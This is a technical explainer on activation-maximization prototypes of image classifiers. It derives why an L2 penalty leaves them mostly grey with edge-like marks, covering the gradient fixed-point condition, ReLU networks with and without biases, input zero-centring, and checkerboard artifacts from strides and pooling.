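# Why an L2 penalty makes activation-maximization prototypes grey and edge-like, and how to read them

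## Activation maximization and the grey images it gives

Activation maximization is a method for studying what a trained neural network responds to. A program starts from a blank or random image and gradually changes its pixels to make one chosen output of the network as large as possible. When that output stands for a class such as "bell pepper", the resulting image is a prototype of the class. Researchers look at prototypes for signs of which features the network uses to recognise the class. This is useful because a classifier can do well on a test by relying on coincidental patterns in its data, and the test result will not show this.

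Activation maximization without constraints usually produces noise, so most versions of the method add some rule about which images are acceptable. One of the oldest is the L2 penalty, which penalizes large pixel values. Prototypes made with it are mostly grey, with scattered edges and patches of colour. To use one as evidence about a classifier, a reader has to know how much of this appearance comes from the network and how much from the penalty.

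### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes in one list of numbers and outputs another. The input list, x, holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and x_i is one entry in it. The network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) takes images 227 pixels wide and 227 high, so its x has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 entries.

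The network processes x in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In the early layers of a convolutional network, the weights form small patterns, called filters, which the network slides across the image to measure how well each one matches at each position. The last layer gives one score, or logit, per class, and S_c(x) denotes the score of class c for the image x.

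A final formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes k. If a network with three classes gives the scores 3, 1 and 0, the softmax returns 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest thinking of the score as the evidence for a class and of the probability as how likely the class is given the evidence for all the classes. The formula sets no upper limit on a score, although the probability cannot exceed 1.

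During training, a program feeds the network labelled images and adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability. Activation maximization starts after training and keeps the weights fixed.

### Climbing the input gradient

Raising one entry of x by a tiny amount can slightly change the score of "bell pepper". The change in the score divided by the change in the entry is the partial derivative ∂S_c/∂x_i. The list of these derivatives, one for each entry of x, is the input gradient. If the derivative for an entry is 0.2, raising that entry by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.02; if it is −0.2, the same change lowers the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all 154,587 derivatives in one backward pass.

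The simplest case is a classifier with a single layer and no nonlinearity. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) write its score as S_c(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per entry of the image x, and b is a constant. The input gradient is w for every image. In a deep network, the gradient depends on x. The score is still approximately linear near any given image, with the gradient at that image in place of w, but this holds only for small changes, so the program has to recompute the gradient after each change.

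Gradient ascent repeats this many times. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the rule for any unit of a network. For a class score it reads:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂S_c/∂x(t)

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and ε is a small number that sets the step size. Each step raises the entries with a positive derivative and lowers those with a negative one, in proportion to the derivative. The program stops after a set number of steps or once the score is high enough. Training works in much the same way, except that it changes the weights instead of the images.

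This core of the method is still in use. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) maximised the class scores of a network that classifies microscope images of tissue, keeping its weights fixed and taking 8,192 steps per image. They optimised each image as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies rather than as raw pixels, partly to reduce fine-grained noise.

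In an example from Nguyen and his co-authors, a program starts from a random image and changes it to raise CaffeNet's "bell pepper" score, with no other constraint. CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet classifier, classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a high-frequency pattern. Carefully tuning the step size does not remove this noise, according to *Feature Visualization*. Yosinski and colleagues list what unconstrained searches tend to produce: extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. The linear classifier shows why pixel values become extreme. Its score keeps rising as x moves in the direction of w, so the search never reaches a maximum.

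### The penalty and its zero point

The L2 penalty gives the search a reason to stop. The program now looks for the image x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

S_c(x) − λ||x||²

||x|| is the L2 norm of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is the straight-line distance between x and the all-zero input, which is the origin of the space of images. Squaring the norm removes the root, so ||x||² is x_1² + x_2² + … over all entries. The user chooses λ, the number of points subtracted from the class score for each unit of ||x||². Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty.

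Because the entries are squared, one entry at 10 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred entries at 1. The penalty therefore tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, which Yosinski and colleagues give as its purpose. Such pixels are rare in photographs and useless to a viewer.

The image the penalty favours depends on what an all-zero input represents. With raw brightness values, it would be a black image. But the developers of most image classifiers compute the average of the training images and subtract it from every input, which is called zero-centring. Yosinski and his co-authors subtracted a separate average for each pixel. Gustav and colleagues subtracted a single average for each colour channel, using the usual ImageNet figures of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue on a scale from 0 to 1, and then divided by the spread of the values.

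After zero-centring, each entry is how much brighter or darker the image is than the average training photograph at that point, so the all-zero input is the mean image. The three ImageNet figures give a slightly warm mid-grey, and a pixel-by-pixel average over a million varied photographs also has hardly any detail. So ||x||² measures how far an image departs from a nearly uniform grey. A black square on the prototype adds about as much to the penalty as a white one, and this grey adds nothing.

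### From hidden units to ImageNet classes

The name "activation maximization" comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a 2009 University of Montreal technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They studied individual units in the second and third layers, rather than classes, to find what each unit responded to. Their networks were deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders trained on images without labels. One set was trained on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, and another on 100,000 patches of natural images, 12 × 12 pixels each.

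They kept the search in bounds by fixing the image's norm instead of subtracting a penalty. The program started from random pixel values and, after each gradient step, rescaled the whole image so that its norm equalled the average norm of the training examples. The total size of x is therefore set in advance, and the search determines only how to distribute it. With a penalty, the search also determines the size, since the image grows only where the gain in score exceeds the added penalty.

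The input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so the image of fixed norm that activates it most is proportional to the unit's own filter. Higher layers have no such formula, and Erhan and his co-authors expected the search to be difficult there because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits, while the patch networks gave gratings and corners. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the different starts no longer led to a single pattern, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the larger images.

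Erhan and colleagues noted that the method yields features, and that it is up to the viewer to decide which examples would fit them. They tried forcing the pixel values into the range of real digit images, but this gave worse results, and they remarked that a result resembling a filter may not need to lie in that range. By that standard, a few marks on an empty background are a good result, even if they look nothing like a photograph.

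Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to classes and introduced the objective S_c(x) − λ||x||² for ImageNet classifiers. They trained their network on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, which cover 1,000 classes. It had five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images, and its top five predictions missed the right class for 17.7%, slightly better than the single 2012 network they had modelled it on. Because the labels tie each output to a known class, they no longer had to search for the unit that responds to geese, for example.

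The search started from an all-zero input and adjusted the pixels by backpropagation with the network's weights fixed. Adding the training-set mean image to the result then turned the zero-centred values back into viewable colours. The search maximized the class score rather than the probability, because the probability can be raised merely by lowering other classes' scores. The paper doesn't give λ, the step size or the number of steps, so readers can't tell from it how strong the penalty was in the published pictures.

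### What the pictures look like

These pictures fall somewhere between photographs and noise. Simonyan and his co-authors say in their caption that a single image captures different aspects of a class's appearance. Yosinski and his co-authors, who wanted better images, called them "slightly discernible". *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, by Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), describes a composite of object parts in different styles, spread over the whole image. It also notes an unnatural distribution of colour and a lack of low-frequency content, meaning the broad, gradual changes of light and colour that fill most of a photograph. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues note that bell pepper prototypes made under an L2 penalty, or under several other simple rules, may show many scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper.

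In the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) call the result of activation maximization a "prototype". They write that the L2 term favors inputs close to the origin, so prototypes in image classification are mostly grey images "with only a few edge and color patterns at strategic locations". They add that these images produce a strong class response but in many cases look unnatural.

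Montavon and colleagues base the remark on looking at the pictures of 2013, which they cite, and do not measure how much of a prototype is grey. They also write the objective with the logarithm of the class probability instead of the score, but the remark concerns the penalty, which is the same. Their phrase "a few patterns at strategic locations" is hard to reconcile with the object parts that Wei and his co-authors found all over the image. The two descriptions agree better on what is missing, since neither includes large areas of sky, grass or skin, which would need many pixels to move away from the mean together.

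These pictures and the remarks about them date from 2013 to 2019, but the L2 term is still in use. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) subtracts it, along with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, when visualising features of an image classifier. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to the strengths of the waves that make up an image, with λ = 0.0001.

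Closeness to the origin doesn't fully explain why an L2 penalty leaves so much of the image grey. If you subtract the mean image from an ordinary photograph and divide every entry by ten, the result is ten times closer to the origin, but every object is still there at low contrast, and no region that had content is completely flat. A penalty on distance could in principle produce faint, complete pictures like this. The 2013 search also started at the mean image, so a grey pixel in its results may be one that the penalty held back or one that the score never moved.

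The edges are harder to explain. The sum of squares ||x||² doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling the entries of x leaves it unchanged. A sharp edge and a soft shadow therefore get the same penalty if their squared values have the same sum, yet edges appear in the prototypes and soft shadows mostly do not.

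## What the penalty does to each pixel

The L2 penalty treats every pixel alike, so differences between pixels in a prototype must come from the class score. One equation gives each pixel's final value in terms of the score and the penalty. Most of what a reader can safely conclude from a grey area depends on this equation.

### The balance at one pixel

Take a single entry x_i and leave the rest of the image alone. Raising it slightly changes the score at the rate ∂S_c/∂x_i. It also changes the penalty: the term λx_i² has the slope 2λx_i, so each further bit of movement away from zero costs more than the one before. As long as the derivative of the score is larger than 2λx_i, raising the entry improves the objective. If it is smaller, lowering the entry does. The search can settle only where the two rates are equal at every entry. With ∇S for the input gradient and x* for the finished prototype,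 this means

∇S(x*) = 2λx*, or x* = ∇S(x*) / (2λ)

Each entry of the prototype is the score's derivative for that entry, multiplied by the same constant. With λ = 0.01 the constant is 50, so a derivative of 0.2 gives an entry of 10, a derivative of −0.2 gives −10, and a derivative of zero gives zero. If entries are measured in the usual brightness levels from 0 to 255, these pixels are ten levels above the mean, ten below it, and at the mean.

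The update rule shows how the search gets there. With the penalty included, one step of gradient ascent is

x(t+1) = (1 − 2ελ) · x(t) + ε · ∇S(x(t))

Each step shrinks the whole image slightly towards the origin, then adds a small multiple of the current gradient. If 2ελ is 0.01, a pixel with no gradient loses 1% of its value per step, and less than 1% of its original value remains after 500 steps. Noise from a random start therefore fades wherever it doesn't affect the score. The equation for x* describes the image at convergence, so an image from a search that stopped early may not satisfy it.

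Jiang, Chan and colleagues derived this condition in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018), a paper mainly about a sampling method that adds random noise to the ascent. They call the interpretation "simple, but not widely-recognized". They write the condition as ∇S(x*) = λx*, without the 2, because they subtract (λ/2)||x||² instead of λ||x||². This doubles the reported λ for the same penalty but doesn't change the images. The λ = 0.1 they used for some ImageNet images would be 0.05 in the objective of Simonyan and his co-authors.

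Simonyan and colleagues came close to this result in their 2013 paper, which presented class prototypes alongside saliency maps. A saliency map shows the size of the input gradient at a given photograph. The condition connects the two techniques because a prototype made with an L2 penalty is a scaled copy of its own input gradient.

### Reading a grey pixel

The penalty's slope is zero at the mean colour, so a very small shift away from it adds almost no penalty. Any pixel for which the score has a nonzero derivative therefore moves off the mean, and the L2 penalty alone never makes a region perfectly flat. But many of these shifts are too small to see. If the pixel with the largest derivative ends 100 levels from the mean, a pixel with a hundredth of that derivative ends one level away and looks grey. A mostly grey prototype therefore means that the score, at that image, is far more sensitive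 to a few pixels than to the rest.

This also explains why the search does not return a faint but complete photograph. Such an image could satisfy the condition only if the gradient were also a complete photograph, but the gradients of ordinary classifiers consist largely of edges and fine texture, for reasons to do with the network.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that the gradients of neural networks usually "barely relate to the input image", which means that real photographs are usually far from meeting the condition. They measure the relation by the alignment of an image and its gradient, defined as |x·∇S| / ||∇S||. Alignment is zero when the two are at right angles and reaches its maximum, ||x||, when one is a multiple of the other. A prototype has the maximum alignment by construction.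 A photograph's alignment is usually much lower, so a search that started from a photograph would move away from it, even if its class score were high.

The derivative in the condition measures only the effect of a small change to one pixel while every other pixel keeps its value in the prototype. Suppose part of a network responds to grass, but only once a large area is green. Turning one pixel of a grey image slightly green then has no effect, so the derivative is zero, even if grass strongly raises the score in photographs. Jiang and colleagues describe the grey pixels in their pictures as uncorrelated with the class. Their equation does not establish this, because a correlation would have to hold over many images and the derivative is calculated at a single image.

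Anything else in the objective also enters the condition. The second penalty that Flovik uses, on differences between neighbouring pixels, is called total variation, or TV. With the activation φ of a feature in place of the class score, the condition becomes

x* = (∇φ(x*) − λ_TV · ∇TV(x*)) / (2λ_L2)

so the prototype mixes the network's sensitivity with a preference for smoothness. Flovik also applies random transformations to the image at each step, which makes the relevant gradient an average over transformed copies.

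If the objective contains the logarithm of the class probability, as in the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, ∇S in the condition becomes ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k∇S_k, the gradient for the chosen class minus the probability-weighted average gradient over all classes. Effects that raise every class score equally cancel out, so a pixel can be grey because it raises the other class scores as much as the chosen one.

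### A linear classifier: a picture of the weights

In a deep network, x* appears on both sides of the equation, so the condition can confirm a prototype but does not give a formula for computing one. The linear classifier S_c(x) = w·x + b is the exception. Its gradient is w everywhere, and

x* = w / (2λ)

The prototype is a picture of the weights, with each pixel's value proportional to its weight. Three pixels with weights 3, −1 and 0 end at 30, −10 and 0 when λ = 0.05, and at 15, −5 and 0 when λ = 0.1. Doubling λ halves the contrast and changes nothing else. The constant b has no effect on the prototype.

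Jiang and his co-authors draw the same conclusion for units in the first convolutional layer. As with a fixed norm, the method should reproduce the unit's filter. First-layer filters can be read directly from the network, so comparing the two is a convenient test of the code. For display, the researchers rescaled the pixel values to the range from −128 to 127 and added 128. This kind of rescaling removes any remaining effect of λ from a linear prototype, and grey in the displayed image still stands for zero.

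### A ReLU network without biases

Most classifiers in this literature use as their nonlinearity the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces z with max(0, z). Each layer also adds constants, called biases, to its weighted sums. Without the biases, a deep network is much like the linear case.

If every pixel value doubles, every weighted sum in the first layer doubles, and so does every ReLU output, because max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z). The same happens in each later layer, so the score doubles too. In general, S(tx) = tS(x) for any t ≥ 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this for networks whose activation and pooling functions scale in the same way. The proof covers common architectures such as AlexNet and VGG once their biases are removed.

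An image x can be written as t·u, where t is its length and u is a direction, meaning an image of norm 1. The objective then becomes

tS(u) − λt²

If a direction u has a positive score S(u), the best length along it is t = S(u)/(2λ), which gives an objective of S(u)²/(4λ). The best direction is therefore the one with the largest S(u), whatever λ is. As in the linear case, changing λ changes only the prototype's contrast, not its pattern. For example, if the best direction scores 2, the prototype has a length of 100 at λ = 0.01 and 10 at λ = 0.1. If no direction has a positive score, the best image is the origin, a blank grey.

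At the optimum, the penalty equals half the score. A user can check this at the end of a run, and a clear mismatch means the search has not converged.

For a network without biases, fixing the image's norm gives the same pattern as an L2 penalty, since both amount to finding the direction that most activates the unit. The choice affects only the brightness of the result. Erhan and his co-authors used a fixed norm in 2009, and *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a search for the image of norm 1 that most activates a unit responding to faces.

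Networks without biases can work well. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases and measured how often the correct class was among the top five predictions. The rate was 79.21% with biases and 78.54% without them for AlexNet, 90.44% and 90.25% for VGG16, and 92.56% and 91.12% for a variant of ResNet-50. They trained the bias-free versions from scratch, so these results don't show that a finished network would stay accurate if its biases were deleted.

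Backpropagation passes a derivative through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input is above zero, a rule that Simonyan et al. write out. In a bias-free network, an all-zero image gives every ReLU an input of exactly zero, so the computed gradient is also zero. The search therefore cannot leave the mean image and has to start from noise instead.

### What biases change

With biases, the score no longer grows in proportion to the contrast. Etmann and his co-authors split the score of a ReLU network into two parts:

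S(x) = x·∇S(x) + β(x)

The second part, β, is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the score's derivative with respect to it. It stays constant as long as the same ReLUs are on. Images with the same ReLUs on form a linear region, and within each region the network is a linear classifier with its own weights. As an image's contrast rises, some ReLUs switch on or off, the image enters a new region, and the gradient changes.

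A toy score with two pixels shows the consequence:

S(x) = x_1 + max(0, 2x_2 − 4)

The bias of −4 keeps the ReLU at zero until x_2 exceeds 2. The best x_1 is 1/(2λ). The best x_2 is either 0, which adds no activation and no penalty, or 1/λ, where the gain minus the penalty is 1/λ − 4. At λ = 0.5, the best image is (1, 0), and the second pixel is grey. At λ = 0.1, the best image is (5, 10), and the second pixel is the stronger of the two, so in this network λ changes the pattern as well as the contrast.

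Gradient ascent from the all-zero image would not find that mark. At x_2 = 0 the ReLU is off, so the derivative with respect to x_2 is zero and the search ends at (5, 0). The objective there is 2.5, compared with 8.5 at (5, 10). Both images satisfy the condition x* = ∇S(x*)/(2λ). The second pixel is grey at (5, 0) only because of where the search started, and a reader can't tell this from the image.

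Two experiments by Hesse and his co-authors indicate how much biases matter in real classifiers. When they lowered the contrast of the ImageNet validation photographs, an ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while that of a version without biases did not. They also compared two ways of scoring pixels. One multiplies each pixel by the derivative at the photograph, the other by the average derivative along the straight line from the all-zero input to the photograph. The two scores agree if the derivatives stay constant along that line. In the ordinary networks, the scores differed by 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG16 and 94% for ResNet-50, and in the bias-free versions by at most 1.2%. These experiments used photographs rather than prototypes, but the results make it unsafe to assume that changing λ leaves the pattern of an ordinary classifier's prototype unchanged.

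The pattern becomes stable when the penalty is very strong or very weak. Under a very strong penalty, the prototype stays so close to the origin that it normally lies in the same linear region, and the picture is the gradient at the mean image. Under a very weak one, the prototype has a large norm, and the biases become small beside the weighted sums. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, for inputs with a large enough norm, the gradient of a random ReLU network is very probably close to that of the same network without biases. The proof applies to random weights, not trained ones, and an image with such a large norm may have pixel values far outside the range a screen can show.

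### At a kink

The score of a ReLU network has a kink wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and at a kink it has no single derivative. Gradient ascent can come to rest there. Consider one pixel with the score

S(x) = 4x − 3·max(0, x − 10)

The slope is 4 below x = 10 and 1 above it. With λ = 0.1, the maximum is at the kink, x = 10, where 2λx is 2, between the two slopes. A slope of 4 would put the maximum at 20 and a slope of 1 would put it at 5, but the slope is 1 at 20 and 4 at 5.

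In general, 2λx* has to be a weighted average of the gradients on the adjoining sides of a kink. *Gradient Flows and Nonlinear Power Methods for the Computation of Nonlinear Eigenfunctions* (2021) gives a condition of this type for convex functions. A classifier's score is not convex, so the form of the condition carries over but the paper's convergence results do not. A maximum can sit at a kink only if the slope falls there. Where the slope rises, as at x_2 = 2 in the two-pixel example, moving to one side or the other always improves the objective.

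A pixel at a kink is no longer an exact copy of any gradient that backpropagation returns, and it may not change with λ. In the example, the pixel stays at 10 for every λ from 0.05 to 0.2. In an actual run, the image tends to jitter around such a point unless the step size shrinks.

### Why the search has an end

The penalty is also useful because the score alone may have no maximum. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that an image moving outward from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves. From then on, the score changes at a constant rate, and if that rate is positive, the score grows without limit. Hein et al. also prove that, under a mild condition, the probability of some class approaches 1 along almost every direction, so even a random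 pattern yields a confident prediction if its contrast is high enough.

A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, so the length of its gradient has a maximum, L. The score can rise by at most L per unit of distance from the origin. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually outgrows the score, however small λ is. The objective therefore has a finite maximum, and the condition on x* implies that x* is at most L/(2λ) from the origin.

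Some newer components, such as normalisation layers and the softmax used in attention, have bounded outputs, according to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025). Where such a layer stops the score from growing, the penalty still outweighs the score at large distances, but the formula S(u)/(2λ) for the prototype's length no longer applies. Batch normalisation in a trained network is an exception because it uses fixed averages from training and so acts like one more set of weights and biases.

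Limiting each pixel to the displayable range would also give a finite maximum. Hein and his co-authors point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because these are bounded. With a linear score, however, such a limit drives every pixel with a nonzero weight to pure black or pure white, even if the weight is tiny. The L2 penalty keeps pixel values proportional to their weights, so a pixel with a weight of 0.01 ends at 1/300 of the value of a pixel with a weight of 3. This proportionality is the penalty's main advantage as a diagnostic tool. It also produces the grey background, because pixels that hardly affect the score stay near zero.

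### Why zero looks grey

The penalty pulls each pixel toward zero, and the colour that zero represents depends on how the developers prepared the network's inputs. ksimonyan's *ILSVRC-2014 model (VGG team) with 16 weight layers* tells users of the VGG16 classifier to subtract 123.68 from red, 116.779 from green and 103.939 from blue. For ResNet-50, the documentation of the neural-network library PyTorch prescribes the procedure that Gustav and his co-authors followed, which scales pixels to between 0 and 1, subtracts each colour's average and divides by its standard deviation (0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue). Multiplied by 255, those averages are almost the same as the VGG16 numbers. In TensorFlow, another such library, the *preprocess input* function uses the VGG-style subtraction by default but can also scale pixels to between −1 and 1.

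| Input format | Colour of an all-zero input (red, green, blue) | One unit of x in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet mean subtracted, no scaling | 124, 117, 104: slightly warm grey | 1 |
| PyTorch's ResNet-50 | 124, 116, 104: slightly warm grey | 57 to 58 |
| Scaled to between −1 and 1 | 127.5 in each: exact mid-grey | 127.5 |
| Raw values from 0 to 1 | 0, 0, 0: black | 255 |

The last column matters when you copy a value of λ from a paper, because a red pixel 58 levels above the mean adds about 3,400 times λ to the penalty in the first format and about λ in the second.

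With raw inputs, the condition is the same, but x_i is now the pixel's brightness. Pixels that don't affect the score turn black, and pixels with a positive derivative appear as bright marks. A negative derivative gives a value below black, which a screen cannot show, so half of the information disappears from the picture. For a linear classifier, the remaining marks come from the same weights as the corresponding marks on grey.

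Nor does the penalty have to be centred on the network's zero. If it is λ||x − r||² for some reference image r, the condition becomes

x* = r + ∇S(x*) / (2λ)

and the marks appear on top of r. Montavon and his co-authors did this with a classifier of handwritten digits, using the average training image of each digit as r. The network classified the resulting prototypes with full certainty. But an average of many handwritten threes is already a blurred three, so the digit's shape in such a prototype comes at least partly from the reference image and is weak evidence about what the classifier learned.

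## Why the remaining marks look like edges

An L2 prototype is a scaled copy of its own input gradient, so any edge in the picture is also an edge in the gradient. These edges come partly from what a classifier has to learn to be accurate, and partly from the structure of convolutional networks, which adds fine detail to the gradient even before training.

### Cancelling what neighbouring pixels share

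The weights of a linear classifier describe how to work out the class from the pixels. How the class changes the pixels is a separate matter, and the two can look quite different. Two pixels are enough to show this. Let the class y be +1 or −1, and let

x_1 = y + d

x_2 = d

The noise d is the same in both pixels, as it would be if the lighting varied from one photograph to the next. Only the first pixel depends on the class, but a high value there may just mean bright light. The second pixel measures the light, so subtracting it always gives the correct class, x_1 − x_2 = y. The best weights are therefore (1, −1).

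With λ = 0.05, the L2 prototype is (10, −10), a bright pixel beside a dark one. The class doesn't affect the second pixel, though a viewer might conclude that the class darkens it. If a third pixel on the other side also measures only the noise d, the smallest weights that cancel d are (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and the prototype is a bright pixel between two darker ones.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same two-input example for brain recordings, with a signal such as a heartbeat as the shared noise. They distinguish the weights from the pattern, which is how strongly each input varies with the quantity that the classifier extracts. They prove that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, and dividing by the variance of the score, gives the pattern. If y has variance 1 and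 d has variance v, the covariance matrix Σ has 1 + v in the top left corner and v everywhere else, so

Σw = (1 + v − v, v − v) = (1, 0)

The score has variance 1, so this is already the pattern: one bright pixel, however strong the noise is.

In another of their examples, the class again shifts only the first input, but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The second input gets the larger weight even though its own correlation with the class is 0.04. Including it raises the correlation between the score and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. Both weights are positive because the noise in the two inputs tends to move in opposite directions. Cancellation therefore gives an edge only if neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, as they usually do in photographs.

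Real pixels also have their own separate noise. If the shared noise has variance v and the separate noise has variance u in each pixel, the best weights are proportional to (1, −v/(v + u)). A shared variance of 4 and a separate variance of 1 give (1, −0.8). Swapping the two variances gives (1, −0.2), which leaves little of the dark side of the edge.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested how far weights and patterns differ in VGG16. For each neuron, they estimated the part of the input that carries the neuron's signal, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from what remained. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. Estimates that followed the neuron's weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did hardly better than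 random directions. Directions fitted to the data did much better in all layers.

Kindermans and his co-authors conclude that the weights largely serve to cancel distracting input. But they found the weights and patterns to be similar in the first layer, which is the only layer that works directly on pixels. Their measurements are therefore better evidence for cancellation between features inside the network than between neighbouring pixels.

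They also replaced the weights with the fitted patterns during backpropagation, and the resulting pictures were close to the original photographs. This suggests, though not conclusively, that cancelling weights are one reason ordinary gradients look so unlike photographs. Patterns fitted to photographs would tend to produce pictures that look like photographs anyway.

### Copies of the first-layer filters

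Backpropagation starts at the score and ends in the first layer, where it turns derivatives for the filters' outputs into derivatives for pixels. Let f_k be the k-th filter and g_k(p) the derivative of the score with respect to that filter's output at position p, before the ReLU. The input gradient is

∇S = Σ_k Σ_p g_k(p) · (f_k placed at p)

The gradient is thus a sum of copies of the filters, one for each filter and position, each multiplied by g_k(p). This multiplier is large where a better match with the filter would raise the score most, and zero where the filter's ReLU is off.

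AlexNet has 96 first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. After training, many of them are edges or stripes at a particular angle, and others are patches of colour. Montavon and his co-authors described the marks in prototypes as edge and colour patterns, and that description also fits these filters.

A single row of pixels shows why edge filters produce edges more readily than flat areas. One copy of a filter with the weights −1 and 1 darkens one pixel and brightens the next, which makes an edge. Brightening ten adjacent pixels by 1 each requires ten copies at successive positions, multiplied by −1, −2, −3 and so on down to −10. If the copies stop there, the next pixel darkens by 10. The filter's weights sum to zero, so no combination of complete copies can change the average brightness of the row.

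First-layer filters don't rule out smooth pictures, however. Some have weights that don't sum to zero, and small filters can combine into smooth patterns. Each of VGG16's 64 filters covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. If 27 of the filters are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others, they can be mixed to give any 3 × 3 patch, and copies at different positions can build any image. AlexNet's 96 filters are larger, but each has 55 × 55 positions, which gives 290,400 multipliers for an image with 154,587 entries. A simple count therefore doesn't exclude any image there either.

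The gradient's appearance therefore also depends on the multipliers, which come from the later layers. A flat area needs multipliers that fit together over many positions, and ordinary backpropagation does not favour this. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* that nothing built into the standard gradient makes it smooth, because it comes from a measure of distance that adds up squared changes pixel by pixel and ignores which pixels are neighbours.

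### Checkerboards from strides and pooling

The multipliers can also contain a regular pattern unrelated to the class. Classifiers shrink the image from layer to layer, often with strided convolutions, which move the filter two or more pixels at a time. As a result, different pixels are multiplied by different sets of filter weights.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The image is 16 × 16 pixels, all with value 1. The filter has weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. With a stride of 2, it covers the image in separate 2 × 2 blocks, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 at three pixels in every block and −1 at the fourth, although the image is uniform. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient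 would be their sum, 2.

Larger filters reduce the problem but don't remove it. With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 2, four of the nine weights apply to some pixels, two to others and only one to the rest. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, where layers with 1 × 1 filters and a stride of 2 pass no gradient to three quarters of their input positions. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains that the backward pass of a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, the same operation that causes checkerboards when networks use it to generate images.

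Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so backpropagation sends the whole derivative to that position, whereas average pooling divides it equally among all positions. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured the spatial frequencies in the gradients of a ResNet-50 layer by layer and found a jump in high frequencies at each max-pooling step. The gradients had clearly less high-frequency content with average pooling. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so at least some of this detail comes from the architecture.

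Pooling cannot be the only source of the high-frequency patterns, because Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for gradient maps from ConvNeXt and ViT, which do not rely on max-pooling. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write in *Feature Visualization* that they do not fully understand why the patterns form, but that strides and pooling seem to be an important part of the explanation.

A classifier can be accurate without the checkerboards. Herdt and co-authors replaced every strided convolution after the first with a smoother way of shrinking the image, and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 73.29% to 73.12% for ResNet-34 and from 76.15% to 76.05% for ResNet-50, and the gradients inside the networks became smoother.

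Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from gradients and used the remainder to predict how a network's output responds to small changes in a photograph. The predictions were almost as good as those from the full gradient. But the fine pattern in a prototype still affects the score. Gradient ascent moves the image along the full gradient, so for small steps every part of the gradient, including the checkerboard, adds to the score.

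These patterns explain grain and fine texture better than they explain a recognisable edge, such as the outline of a beak. A checkerboard from a deeper layer can be coarser, because two adjacent positions in a half-resolution layer span four pixels of the original image.

### One mark or many copies

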